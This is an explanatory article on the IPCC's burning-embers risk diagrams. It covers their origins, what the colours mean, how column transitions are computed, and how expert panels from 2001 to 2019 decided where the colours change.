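# The IPCC's burning-embers diagrams and their possible use for AI risk

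## What the diagram shows and why the IPCC drew it

A burning-embers diagram, or embers diagram, is a chart of climate risk in which columns change colour as global temperature rises. Each column stands for one risk or group of risks, and the colour at a given height shows how serious a group of scientists judged that risk to be at that amount of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate science for governments, published the first one in 2001 and has drawn many more since. The white, yellow and red of the first diagram gave the chart its nickname. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) gathered every column into one database in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, and almost 90% of the columns come from the most recent completed round of reports.

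### Reading the 2001 figure

The 2001 figure has two panels. The left one plots past global temperature and the range that climate models projected up to 2100, which reached about 6°C above the 1990 level. The right one has five coloured columns. According to the caption in the IPCC's *Working Group II* summary (2001), white marks impacts that are neutral or small, whether good or bad. Yellow marks harm to some systems, or low risks, and red marks more widespread or greater harm. A reader can pick a temperature on the left and follow it across to see the colour of each column at that temperature.

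The scale measures warming from 1990, when the world was 0.6°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, the baseline in use today. A reading of 2°C on the figure therefore corresponds to about 2.6°C above pre-industrial levels.

One column of the diagram covers large-scale singular events, the IPCC's term for abrupt breaks such as a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet or a shutdown of the North Atlantic's overturning circulation. At 1°C and 2°C above 1990, the risk is "very low", in the wording of an earlier grey version of the figure. At 4°C the column is yellow. *Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern* (Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues, 2001), the chapter behind the figure, puts the start of harm in this column above about 3°C. The column turns red only near the top, at about 5.5°C above pre-industrial levels according to *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues,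 2020), a history of the diagram by IPCC authors.

So the column shows roughly where the scientists began to worry, but it leaves out a good deal. It has no separate marks for the ice sheet and the ocean current. It gives no probabilities, and Smith and colleagues wrote that nobody had a way to estimate them for certain disruptive events. It doesn't show when the damage would occur, which could be decades or millennia after the warming that caused it. It also doesn't show how quickly the temperature rises, although they had no doubt that 3°C of warming within 50 years could be far worse than 3°C spread over 100 or 200. The figure also omits the cost of keeping the temperature below any given level.

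The evidence for this column was also thin. Smith and colleagues drew on a small set of studies to suggest that large breaks might start to emerge at 4–5°C. They had only low to medium confidence, a rating based on evidence and agreement, that rapid and large warming would cross such thresholds. The 2001 columns did not show these ratings, so readers could not tell from the figure alone which colours were well supported and which were tentative.

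Reading across the columns at one temperature shows that the same warming can be harmful in some columns and close to neutral in others. For warming of up to about 2°C above 1990 levels, Smith and colleagues expected coral reefs to bleach, glaciers to retreat, many extreme weather events to become more frequent, and market sectors in many developing countries to suffer net losses. They expected the effect on the world economy to be a gain or loss of a few per cent. The spread between columns is narrower in the 2022 version, which C2ES's *The IPCC's latest* (2022) summarised as showing high risk in every category from around 2°C above pre-industrial levels.

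### Who writes the reports and who approves them

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, according to the IPCC's factsheet *What is the IPCC?* (2021). The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess published research and use a defined vocabulary to state how certain each finding is, according to the factsheet's 2024 edition.

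The IPCC's Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers the reduction of emissions. Each assessment consists of a report from each group and a Synthesis Report that combines them. The assessments that matter for the embers diagram are the third (2001), the fourth (2007), the fifth (2014) and the sixth, whose impacts report appeared in 2022 and Synthesis Report in 2023. The IPCC also publishes shorter Special Reports on single topics between assessments.

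Work on a seventh assessment has begun, but governments have not agreed when its reports will be published. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on both the budget and the timetable. Governments then agreed the 2027 budget at an online session in early December and put off the talks on timing, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported.

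A full IPCC report has many chapters, preceded by a short Summary for Policymakers. Scientists draft both, and governments endorse them under different procedures, described in the IPCC's factsheet *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (2024). The summary requires "approval", which means that government delegates go through it line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, until the delegates agree on the text. The scientists check that every change still matches the chapters. The chapters require only "acceptance", which means that governments recognise them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without reviewing them line by line.

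Any member country of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. Delegates settle the wording by consensus rather than majority vote, and the IPCC's *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (1998, last amended in 2013) require them to use their best endeavours to reach it. If they cannot reach consensus on a report, the IPCC explains the differing views and records them on request.

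The review that the embers diagram must pass depends on which part of the report it appears in. The grey version of 2001, printed sideways in chapter 19, needed only acceptance. The coloured version appeared in the Summary for Policymakers, where delegates from every participating government could object to it. An updated diagram failed to get through that stage in 2007.

### The word "dangerous"

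The diagram grew out of Article 2 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which later climate agreements rest. Article 2 sets the goal of holding greenhouse gases at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* also requires reaching that level within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, keeps food production from coming under threat, and allows economic development to proceed sustainably. Article 2 doesn't specify a temperature or a concentration, so the governments that signed it had not agreed on where danger begins.

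Scientists could not supply the number by research alone. Smith and colleagues wrote that they "cannot answer" the question of what is dangerous, because danger depends on both how negative the effects are and how unacceptable people find them. Research can estimate how much of a coral reef will die at a given temperature, but people who agree on that estimate can still disagree about whether the loss is acceptable, because they hold different values. The IPCC's Synthesis Report, *Climate Change 2001* (2001), also noted that the basis for calling something dangerous will vary among regions, with the local consequences and the capacity to cope.

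The IPCC's principles also require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", and the organisation describes its assessments as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its authors may tell governments what is likely to happen at 2°C, but may not tell them to stay below it. Chapter 19 was therefore limited to setting out how impacts grow with temperature, so that readers could decide for themselves where danger starts.

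Article 2 refers to greenhouse gas concentrations, but the diagram's axis shows temperature. Smith and colleagues considered several measures for the axis, including emissions, concentrations and changes in regional climate. They chose global mean temperature because they could relate most impact studies to it, and because it was the easiest measure of climate change to relate back to concentrations. Even so, a single concentration target can correspond to quite different temperatures on the diagram. In their calculations, a carbon dioxide concentration of 550 parts per million corresponded to anywhere from 1 to 3°C of warming above 1990, with more to follow as the climate slowly adjusted.

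### Five reasons for concern

The five columns of the 2001 figure are the "reasons for concern", broad groups of risk that Smith and colleagues took from the debates and literature on climate change.

*Unique and threatened systems* have narrow ranges and are very sensitive to climate, such as coral reefs, tropical glaciers and some indigenous communities. *Extreme weather events* include floods, droughts, storms and fires. The *distribution of impacts* concerns who bears the harm, as when developing countries lose while richer and cooler ones gain for a time. *Aggregate impacts* are worldwide totals, such as net economic damage or the number of people worse off. *Large-scale singular events* are the abrupt changes already described.

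The grey version of the figure had short labels along each column, and the text of the chapter stated at what temperature harm begins:

| Reason for concern | Harm begins (above 1990) | Label at lower temperatures | Label at higher temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Below about 2°C | Risks to some | Risks to many |
| Extreme weather events | Below about 2°C | Increase | Large increase |
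| Distribution of impacts | Below about 2°C | Negative for some regions | Negative for most regions |
| Aggregate impacts | About 2–3°C | Positive or negative market impacts; majority of people adversely affected | Net negative in all metrics |
| Large-scale singular events | Above about 3°C | Very low | Higher |

According to Zommers and colleagues, the list had three "lines of evidence" in early drafts: unique systems, aggregate impacts and large-scale events. The authors added the distribution of impacts and extreme weather later, after their debates had convinced them that no single measure would capture the range of risks that mattered to policy.

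Expressing all damage in dollars lets readers compare sectors and regions, and weigh the damage against the cost of cutting emissions. Smith and colleagues acknowledged these advantages, but objected that deaths, lost species and lost cultural heritage have no market price, and that attempts to assign one often capture their value poorly. The total also depends on ethical choices, such as how much less to count future losses. Many studies of the time left out changes in extreme weather and large-scale events.

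The objection that probably did most to shape the figure is that a global total lets gains for some people cancel losses for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mild warming earns a rich region with a $50 trillion economy 1%, or $500 billion, while a poor region with a $10 trillion economy and four times the population loses 4%, or $400 billion. The world total is a gain of $100 billion, although four in five people are worse off. The label on the aggregate column describes this kind of case, in which market impacts may be positive overall while most people lose.

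Smith and colleagues kept the economic total as one of five columns and did not merge them, which they wrote did not appear possible "or perhaps even appropriate". They also declined to say whether any one reason for concern was more important than the others. A finance ministry may look first at aggregate impacts and a small island state at unique and threatened systems, and the diagram does not show which reading is correct. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that policymakers would have to combine the five reasons for themselves.

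The diagram combines measurement and judgment. Its axis shows temperature, which thermometers record for the past and models project for the future, while its colours show the conclusions a group of experts reached after reading the literature. Mahony and Hulme (2012) interviewed 11 scientists involved in the diagram's development. In *The Colour of Risk*, they find that the diagram also reflects values, because red suggests danger to viewers before any government has decided what is dangerous.

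The two parts can also change separately. Between the 2001 report and a 2018 Special Report, the temperature at which IPCC authors judged the risk of large-scale singular events to be high fell from about 5.5°C to below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Zommers and colleagues attribute the fall to new findings in climate science, including evidence that ice sheets had shrunk during an earlier warm period when the world was at most 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times.

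## How risk is coded as colour along a temperature scale

The colours of the embers diagram go back to an older chart modelled on traffic lights. The chart appeared in *Targets and indicators of climatic change* (Rijsberman and Swart, 1990), a report for the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a forerunner of the IPCC. Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart used it again in a 1991 paper. Its three solid blocks of colour were green up to 1°C above pre-industrial levels, amber from 1°C to 2°C, and red above 2°C. The chart covered sea-level rise in the same way.

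Vellinga and Swart wanted to propose targets. They wrote that the goal must be to "go for the green light" and in any case to avoid the red one, which meant holding warming well below 2°C and sea-level rise well below 50 centimetres. According to Mahony and Hulme, nobody had previously used a maximum temperature change to frame a target for global climate policy. The Stockholm Environment Institute's website describes Rijsberman and Swart's report as the key source of the 2°C target, though the institute also published the report.

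Participants at a workshop in Rotterdam in April 1990 agreed on the targets, according to the institute's (SEI's) own summary of the report. They accepted that the science was uncertain, and the report gave this as a reason to review the targets from time to time. The chart's colours changed abruptly at exact temperatures, so it did not show this uncertainty.

### Design choices in 2001

A diagram in the first draft of the IPCC's 2001 chapter put the threshold of harm at the same temperature for every line of evidence. The authors then gave each line its own threshold and tried a green, yellow and red colour scheme.

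The authors dropped green because people who saw the draft took it to mean "no risk", and they thought some risk was present even at low warming. One of them also found green less attractive. They replaced it with white, which has no such association for most viewers. The definition hardly changed, however. In the IPCC's longer Technical Summary of 2001, white means "no or virtually neutral impact or risk", which is close to the reading of green that the authors wanted to avoid.

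Other chart-makers kept green but gave it a different meaning. A chart in *Limits to warming*, which the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) wrote for a parliamentary committee before the IPCC's 2007 report, uses green for positive effects, yellow for limited negative effects and red for large negative ones.

The IPCC team also considered a colour for benefits. One draft had a blue zone at the bottom of the aggregate impacts column, up to a degree or two of warming, because several economic studies, some by an economist on the team, had found that slight warming would bring the world a net gain. Others disagreed, and a prominent study by the economist William Nordhaus found losses from the start. After some controversy, the team removed the blue. The final version uses white for both small gains and small losses, so a reader can't tell a column with modest benefits from one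 with no effects.

The blurred edges were deliberate too. An environmental economist on the team later said that they did not want the chart to work like an on-off switch, because the evidence could not support calling 1.9°C acceptable and 2.1°C unacceptable. In the caption, the IPCC warns readers to treat the temperatures as approximate and "not as absolute thresholds". *Threshold, budget and deadline*, a paper on how people frame climate limits, argues that the diagram was nevertheless critical in establishing the idea of a temperature threshold, although the IPCC never explicitly prescribed one.

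The authors chose the order of the columns because it was the most visually appealing, according to an environmental scientist whom Mahony and Hulme interviewed. In this order, the yellow starts progressively higher from the second column to the fifth, forming a rising diagonal across the figure. The diagonal has no meaning in itself, and the order does not rank the columns by importance.

The chapter's greyscale version could make harm appear to start at a higher temperature, because pale yellow nearly vanishes in grey. A reviewer for the German government warned that a black-and-white copy of the draft made serious effects seem to begin only at 2 to 3°C, even though coral was already bleaching and glaciers were retreating.

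### What the colours mean

The 2001 definitions were loose, and the IPCC's authors had no written rule for telling yellow from red. In 2014 the IPCC named the levels, set a test for each and added purple above red. *IPCC Reasons for Concern regarding climate change risks* (O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2017) explains how the IPCC's authors applied the tests. The right-hand column below follows Marbaix and colleagues' wording for the current scale.

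| Colour | Meaning in 2001 | Risk level since 2014 | Test since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Neutral, or small gains or losses | Undetectable | No impacts are detectable and attributable to climate change |
| Yellow | Harm to some systems, or low risks | Moderate | Impacts are detectable and attributable to climate change with at least medium confidence |
| Red | Harm that is more widespread or greater | High | Severe and widespread impacts |
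| Purple | (no such colour) | Very high | Very high risk of severe impacts, with significant irreversibility or persistent hazards, and limited ability to adapt |

The tests are based on the IPCC's criteria for "key risks", meaning those severe enough to be relevant to the meaning of "dangerous" in the climate convention. The criteria cover the probability, timing and size of the harm, whether it is lasting or irreversible, and how far people could reduce it. A risk can count as high based on one criterion. To count as very high, it must be high on all of them, and in particular the ability to adapt must be limited.

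The meaning of white changed the most. In 2001 it meant little or no harm, but since 2014 it has meant that scientists have not detected an impact and attributed it to climate change. Detection means showing that something, such as a crop yield, has changed, and attribution means showing that climate change contributed to it. A column can therefore be white because nothing has happened, or because scientists have not yet been able to show that it has.

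In 2014, IPCC authors concluded that nobody had detected global aggregate impacts and attributed them to climate change with enough confidence, so under the new test they left that column white at the temperatures of the time. They used projections for further warming and placed the start of moderate risk at about 1.6°C because of expected species losses and economic damage. The extreme weather column showed slightly less risk at low warming than it had in the update of the 2007 assessment. Zommers and colleagues think the attribution requirement probably contributed to this, along with clearer criteria and more precise temperatures.

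A column can also be white at temperatures where people are harmed, because it shows only the risk added by human-caused warming. Mahony and Hulme point out that every version of the diagram shows virtually no risk from extreme weather at some temperature below that of 1990, although storms and droughts killed people long before then.

The evidence needed for yellow was often specific. O'Neill and colleagues based the yellow in the distribution column mainly on lower wheat yields in Europe and South Asia, which scientists had attributed to climate change with at least medium confidence. Scientists had also detected higher yields in some places, including northern Europe and South America, but the scale has no colour for these.

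Red requires more interpretation. For extreme weather, the authors placed the change to high risk at about 1.6°C of warming, which model averages would not exceed before about 2035. By then, 25–30% of days were projected to reach a maximum temperature that only 10% of days exceeded between 1961 and 1990. O'Neill and colleagues describe the choice as "somewhat subjective", because few studies had projected how such heat would affect people and ecosystems. The authors still had to judge that the heat would cause severe and widespread harm.

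Whether a column reaches purple depends largely on the capacity to adapt. Unique and threatened systems reach it at around 2.6°C, where many ecosystems have little ability to adjust. The distribution column reaches it only at about 4.6°C, where crop and water losses are large and farmers are limited in what they can do. The column for large-scale singular events doesn't reach it even at 5.6°C, the highest warming in the figure. An ice sheet might take a millennium to melt, which could give people enough time to adapt, and later cuts in warming might still limit the loss.

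### Drawing a column from numbers

A designer draws each colour transition in a column using two temperatures, the warming at which the colour starts to change and the warming at which the change is complete. For some columns, the experts also give a midpoint, where the colour is halfway through the change. They settle these values by reading and discussing the literature. Software then fills each stretch between transitions with a solid colour and blends the colours within the transitions. Marbaix and colleagues describe this structure and use it to store the columns in their database.

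The column for large-scale singular events makes a good example. O'Neill and colleagues give these values, in degrees above pre-industrial levels:

- White to yellow: from 0.6°C to 1.6°C
- Yellow to red: from 1.6°C to 4.0°C
- Red to purple: not reached by 5.6°C

If the blend is even, the share of the colour change completed at a temperature *T* is:

share = (*T* − start) / (end − start)

At 1.1°C, the first transition is (1.1 − 0.6) / (1.6 − 0.6) = 50% complete, so the column is pale yellow. At 1.6°C it is fully yellow. At 2.0°C, the second transition is (2.0 − 1.6) / (4.0 − 1.6) = 17% complete, so the column is yellow with a tinge of orange. The column is orange at 2.8°C, halfway through this transition, and solid red from 4.0°C upwards.

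An even blend loses some of what the authors concluded. They judged that the risk rises faster between 1.6 and 2.6°C than it does above that, because of the evidence that ice sheets shrank in an earlier warm period. A midpoint can show this. Suppose, as an invented value, that they put it at 2.2°C. The colour then makes the first half of its change between 1.6 and 2.2°C and the second half between 2.2 and 4.0°C:

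| Warming | Change from yellow to red, even blend | With an invented midpoint at 2.2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6°C | 0% | 0% |
| 2.0°C | 17% | 33% |
| 2.2°C | 25% | 50% |
| 2.8°C | 50% | 67% |
| 4.0°C | 100% | 100% |

The start and end are the same in both cases, but the column is visibly redder at 2°C in the second. The percentages are positions in a blend of colours, not probabilities.

The IPCC has published the numbers behind its columns only since 2018. Researchers got earlier values by measuring the colours in the printed figures, which introduces an error of about 0.1°C. Marbaix and colleagues consider this error small compared with the uncertainty about the risks themselves. O'Neill and colleagues warn that converting the 2014 values to a pre-industrial baseline makes them look more precise than they are. This conversion is why so many of the temperatures above end in .6.

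### The temperature axis and its alternatives

O'Neill and colleagues note that a global temperature axis makes risk simpler to communicate because it uses a single number. But harm comes from local heat, rain and sea level, so authors have to work out what a given global temperature means in each place. Marbaix and colleagues note that this translation adds uncertainty.

The zero point of the axis is easy to misread. A 2009 report from a climate conference in Copenhagen reprinted the diagram with a line marking the 2°C limit. Mahony and Hulme explain that the line is at about 1.4°C on the axis because the limit is measured from pre-industrial times and the axis from 1990.

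Later reports measure warming from the 1850–1900 average. Human activity had probably warmed the world by about 0.1°C before then. Estimates of past warming also change as data improve, and the revisions made for the sixth assessment would shift the fifth assessment's columns by 0.08°C. Marbaix and colleagues left the old columns unchanged because this shift was small compared with the roughly 1°C by which new evidence about impacts had moved some transitions.

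Columns for ocean risks need a further conversion because the underlying studies often use sea-surface temperature, which rises more slowly than the global average. The IPCC multiplies sea-surface warming by 1.44, so a risk that begins at 1°C of sea-surface warming appears at 1.44°C on the global axis. Observations from the 20th century suggest a factor of about 1.25. In models, the factor can be as high as about 1.5, and Marbaix and colleagues kept 1.44 because the risk estimates rest mainly on model projections.

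Some risks fit poorly on a temperature axis, and the IPCC's 2014 Synthesis Report gave three of them their own axes. O'Neill and colleagues explain where the colours fall on each axis.

For ocean acidification, the axis shows the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Risk to marine life is moderate at around 380 parts per million, becomes high at about 500 and is very high beyond about 700. These values exclude the effects of warming, which makes corals and crustaceans vulnerable at lower concentrations.

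For *sea level*, the axis is the rise above the 1986–2005 average. Risk is moderate at about 10 centimetres, high at about 100, and becomes very high between 100 and 200. Coastal damage has grown mostly because more people and property are on the coast, which makes it hard to attribute the damage to climate change. The rule for yellow was therefore relaxed to require only that the rise in the sea itself be attributable, which it was.

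The risk levels for the *rate of climate change* come from comparing how fast a species' zone of suitable climate moves as the world warms with how fast the species can move. Moderate risk begins when the zones move faster than the slowest trees can spread across flat land. High risk begins when they outrun the fastest trees, and very high risk when they outrun the typical species in every group assessed, including rodents, primates and carnivores. The result depends on terrain, and even a fast-moving animal has nowhere cooler to go if it lives on a mountaintop.

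### Paired columns for adaptation

Harm depends on social conditions as well as warming. A heatwave of a given strength, for example, kills fewer people where homes have air conditioning. The 2014 columns included only adaptation that needs no coordinated planning. The studies behind them made very different assumptions about future society, and some left out social change altogether.

O'Neill and colleagues compared studies of hunger and found that the total number of people at risk depends much more on how societies develop than on how much the climate warms. A single column showing the risk of hunger by temperature would therefore hide the more important factor. The 2014 report sketched a version of the diagram with an extra axis for exposure and vulnerability, but only as a concept.

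The IPCC's two Special Reports of 2019 used a simpler method and drew the same risk more than once under different assumptions. The report on oceans and ice did this for four kinds of coast, including large cities and atoll islands. One version assumed that people do only slightly more to protect themselves than they do now, and the other assumed a "maximum potential response", which could include moving whole populations. The report on land drew separate columns for different paths of social and economic development. The difference in colour between paired columns at the same height is an estimate of how much risk people could avoid.

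That estimate is only as realistic as the better case. The maximum response in the oceans report assumes minimal financial, social and political barriers, so its column shows what would be possible in favourable conditions, but not how likely those conditions are.

The meaning of "high adaptation" also varies from one pair of columns to the next. Marbaix and colleagues compare two standard scenarios. In one, governance is effective and populations grow slowly, so adapting is easy but people need to adapt less. In the other, economic growth is slow and inequality persists, so people need to adapt a great deal but struggle to do so. "High adaptation" describes the first scenario if it means low vulnerability, but it could describe the second if it means large efforts. The IPCC has no agreed definition. Only 29 risks, a little more than a quarter of the total, have columns for at least two levels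 of adaptation.

### Limits of the code

A blur between two colours can mean that harm grows gradually with temperature, that scientists are unsure where a threshold lies, or that experts disagree, and the figure looks the same in all three cases. In the column for unique and threatened systems, O'Neill and colleagues placed the change from yellow to red between about 1.1 and 1.6°C to reflect risks that generally increase over that range. In the column for large-scale singular events, the long blur up to 4°C reflects uncertainty about the Greenland ice sheet, which may have a threshold beyond which it is bound to melt almost entirely. Scientists can locate that threshold only somewhere between about 1 and 4°C.

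Since the sixth assessment cycle, each transition has had a confidence level, which gives readers some help. But that confidence depends partly on how wide the transition is drawn. Zommers and colleagues describe how experts working on the 2019 land report had to balance the two, because a narrower transition usually meant lower confidence in it. The same evidence may therefore appear as a narrow transition with low confidence or a wide one with high confidence.

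The colour also combines likelihood and severity. Both are among the criteria for key risks, and a high score on either can turn a column red. A reader who sees red can't tell whether the authors think serious damage is nearly certain or a catastrophe is merely possible, though the two might call for quite different responses. O'Neill and colleagues defend the broad levels as a way to combine different risks and many kinds of evidence, some of it without numbers. They accept that combining risks hides detail, and their version of the diagram names the individual risks that decided each transition.

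Marbaix and colleagues point out that risk can also grow within a level without any change in colour. This problem is worst at the highest level, purple. The column for unique and threatened systems is purple at both 3°C and 5°C, although the risks to coral reefs, mountains and the Arctic continue to increase. Readers can also misinterpret the absence of purple from a column. The 2018 Special Report assessed risks only up to relatively low levels of warming, so a colour missing from its diagrams may only mean that the report did not assess higher levels.

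The single temperature axis does not show the speed of warming, as the IPCC acknowledged in its 2001 caption, so studies that reach 2°C in different decades are plotted at the same height. The later column for the rate of change partly addresses this, and O'Neill and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to the temperature columns. It covers the movement of species but gives little information about how fast people can adapt.

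The temperature axis also doesn't show where impacts occur. The geographer Diana Liverman argued in 2009 that the diagram leaves out the complex geography of climate impacts to present one global picture, a criticism that Mahony and Hulme discuss. The column for the distribution of impacts partly addresses this by showing that harm is uneven, but not where it falls. In its 2022 report, the IPCC drew columns for separate regions, including Africa, Australasia, Europe and North America. These cover about half the world, and Marbaix and colleagues found none that focus on Asia, South America or small islands.

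## How experts decide where the colours change

Small groups of experts, rather than a model, set the temperatures at which a column changes colour. They judge how much warming it takes for the harm to meet the test for the next risk level. In 2001 they did this by discussing it in meetings. In 2019 one IPCC report used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgments where data do not settle a question. Other teams have since used different versions of it.

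### Meetings in 2001

The 2001 chapter team placed the transitions during its regular meetings and adjusted them after experts and governments commented on drafts. The team worked in whole degrees and settled each position by consensus. Zommers and colleagues write that this process was not conducted or documented systematically.

Team members explained some of the process in interviews. An earth system scientist pointed to places on a printed copy of the diagram where the team had a few data points and places where it had none. He compared the result to a picture that has gone out of focus, so that only the shades remain. An environmental economist said that the team had no algorithm for calculating the numbers, and that they looked at the evidence and then used "value judgements".

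With so little data, the diagram depended partly on who was on the team. For example, the column for large-scale singular events was included largely because one author worked on tipping points, which was then a new field.

Another environmental economist said the authors made the columns "a bit more red than we actually had agreed on" because everybody was exhausted from arguing and assumed that nobody would take the figure seriously. The economist now thinks this was a big mistake, because people did take it seriously. Some other interviewees described the transitions as "extremely conservative". These are memories of meetings held years earlier, and the 2001 report doesn't list who proposed which temperature and why, so readers can't tell which account is right or how far the red moved.

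Even if the economist is right, the 2001 colours did not necessarily exaggerate the risk. Later authors, with more evidence, moved most of the transitions to lower temperatures, which made the columns redder. The 2001 procedure was flawed because it gave readers no way to tell whether a colour came from evidence or fatigue.

### Criteria in 2007

The chapter's next team was almost entirely new. Only two of its 19 authors had worked on the 2001 version. They drew up seven criteria for deciding which vulnerabilities to climate change were "key":

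- the size of the impacts
- their timing
- how long they last and whether they are reversible
- the potential for adaptation
- how the impacts and vulnerabilities are distributed
- how likely they are, and how confident scientists are in that estimate
- the importance of the system at risk

The authors applied the first six and left the seventh to policymakers, because how much a system matters is a question of values.

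The division is less clear than it looks. An author who calls an impact large has compared unlike things, such as lost species and lost income. The distribution of impacts is a reason for concern only to someone who cares how harm is shared. Dropping the seventh criterion removed the most openly political judgment, but the other six still require some value judgments.

The authors placed the transitions by compiling the evidence for each reason for concern and then agreeing on a position. For extreme weather, they combined Working Group I's findings on changes in the frequency and intensity of extremes with other chapters' accounts of the damage. They later argued that the results were robust because the judgments had passed three rounds of IPCC review and governments had approved them in the summaries. That argument is only partly convincing, because review can show that a judgment survived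 objections but not how the authors arrived at it.

Reviewers for *Nature* and *Science* criticised an updated version of the diagram as subjective and asked for the decisions behind it to be easier to trace and better supported. Another journal published it in 2009. Maarten Hajer complained that IPCC authors invoked expert judgment as a "magical formula" without explaining their reasoning. He was then the director of PBL, which reviewed the 2007 report after errors were found in it.

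The lack of a record also makes it hard to explain why the colours moved. Across the columns, the average midpoint between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 diagram to 1.5°C in the update. Zommers and colleagues think new science explains most of the changes, and they can identify some of it, such as better information on vulnerable regions in Africa. But nearly all the diagram's authors had also changed, and nobody can now separate the two effects precisely.

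### Key risks and confidence levels in 2014

In 2014 the team that wrote the corresponding chapter first placed the transitions based on the literature, then checked them against 102 key risks that authors across the Working Group II report had identified in their own subjects. The team sorted these risks into eight categories, matched the categories to the five reasons for concern, and confirmed or revised each transition.

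This gave specialists on subjects such as farming and the oceans a say in colours that a single team had previously chosen. However, the authors still settled the final temperatures by group consensus.

The 2014 assessment and a later paper by the same group also introduced confidence levels for the transitions. The experts had high confidence in where moderate risk begins for extreme weather and for unique and threatened systems, partly because many studies had by then attributed impacts to climate change. They had only medium confidence in the transitions for large-scale singular events because the timing of ice-sheet loss was very uncertain.

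### The 2019 land report, step by step

The Special Report on Climate Change and Land was the first IPCC report to follow a formal elicitation protocol for its columns. Hurlbert, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) set out the protocol and long tables of the evidence in *Risk management and decision-making in relation to sustainable development Supplementary Material*.

The team borrowed from two existing methods. In the Delphi method, experts answer questions separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. This protects quieter members from dominant ones. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a small group of experts meets with a trained facilitator and discusses the individual answers until it agrees on one. The discussion lets the experts find out why their answers differ.

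Before starting, the team fixed the research question, the rules for choosing experts, the materials, and how to collect and analyse the answers. Fixing these in advance makes them harder to change once the answers are in. Eight of the report's authors, from different chapters, regions and disciplines, then took part.

The team reviewed more than 300 journal articles and entered the findings in a shared database. The published tables list what each study measured, which climate scenario it used, what it found at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5°C of warming, and how much people could adapt. Many temperature cells are empty because the study gave no result for that level of warming.

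The tables also reveal some shortcuts. One entry cites a study that found rice yields fell by 10% for each 1°C rise in night-time temperature during the dry season. The table lists losses of 10% for 1°C of warming, 20% for 2°C, and so on up to 50% for 4.5°C. This assumes that losses keep growing at about the same rate and that local nights warm as much as the global average. Both assumptions are open to challenge, but readers can at least see them, which they could not in 2001.

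Most of the studies varied only the climate and kept society as it is today. The team therefore drew one set of columns for present-day conditions and another for two paths of development. The evidence on water stress, like the earlier studies of hunger, shows a larger effect from development than from warming. Hurlbert and colleagues list estimates by Byers and colleagues of how many people in drylands would be exposed and vulnerable to water stress in 2050. At 2°C of warming, the figure is 82 million on the more sustainable path and 864 million on the more unequal one. On the unequal path, raising the warming from 1.5 to 3°C increases the figure only from 783 to 919 million.

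A third set of columns replaced temperature with the area of land used for bioenergy crops, to show the risks of a measure meant to limit warming.

*Agreeing on thresholds.* The experts then defined the risk levels with numbers. For example, they counted a risk as moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land (300 million hectares is roughly the area of India). These numbers are easier to apply than a phrase like "severe and widespread", but the experts still had to choose them, and a risk could be moderate by one measure but not by the other. Zommers and colleagues, some of whom worked on the land report, think it could have defined its measures more clearly.

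In the first round, every expert privately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for each transition in each column, with reasons. With three transitions per column, each expert gave nine temperatures for each column, or 72 from a full panel of eight. The organisers removed the names, combined the answers and showed everyone a plot of the spread.

In the second round, the experts could change their numbers and their reasons. To do this, they usually went back to the literature on transitions where their first answer differed from the others. The organisers again removed the names and shared the results.

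In the third and final round, the experts met for a discussion. One of them presented a column, explained the proposed transitions and cited the studies behind them. A facilitator made sure the group considered competing views, and the experts discussed each transition until they reached consensus.

### The food stability column

The column for food stability, which concerns how reliable food supplies are, shows what the rounds can and can't do. Zommers and colleagues published the spread of answers for its three transitions:

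| Transition | Spread of answers from first to second round |
|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | Narrowed |
| Moderate to high | Hardly changed |
| High to very high | Narrowed |

The spread may have narrowed because the experts learned from each other's evidence, or because they simply moved towards the middle of the group. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a senior colleague, but an expert who sees that everyone else chose a lower temperature may still feel pressure to conform. The spread for the middle transition did not narrow, which is some evidence against simple conformity, because a general pull towards the average should have narrowed it too.

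After two rounds of reading and revision, the experts still disagreed about where high risk starts, and they resolved this only by talking. In the finished column, the risk is roughly high at 1.5°C, according to Marbaix and colleagues. The column does not show that the experts had disagreed.

Discussion also helped the experts agree on what the criteria meant. Risk counts as very high only if the ability to adapt is limited, and at first the experts had different ideas of what counted as adaptation or as a limit to it. Two people can accept the same forecast of crop losses and still choose different temperatures if only one of them assumes that farmers can switch crops. Once the group had agreed on such points, the range for very high risk narrowed. The experts also worked out how to weigh studies that used different methods, such as economic models and observations of past harm.

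### Why a narrower transition usually costs confidence

A policymaker would rather hear that high risk begins between 1.8 and 2.0°C than between 1 and 3°C. But the narrower claim is easier to get wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight experts place the midpoint of a transition at these temperatures:

1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6°C

A range from 1.4 to 2.6°C includes all eight answers. A range from 1.6 to 2.0°C is a third as wide but includes only five. Because a confidence level reflects agreement as well as evidence, the group would have to assign lower confidence to the narrower range, even though the answers are the same.

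The 2022 report illustrates the trade-off between precision and confidence. For one transition in the column for global aggregate impacts, it gives two ranges, with more confidence in the wider one. Few other columns give two ranges for a transition.

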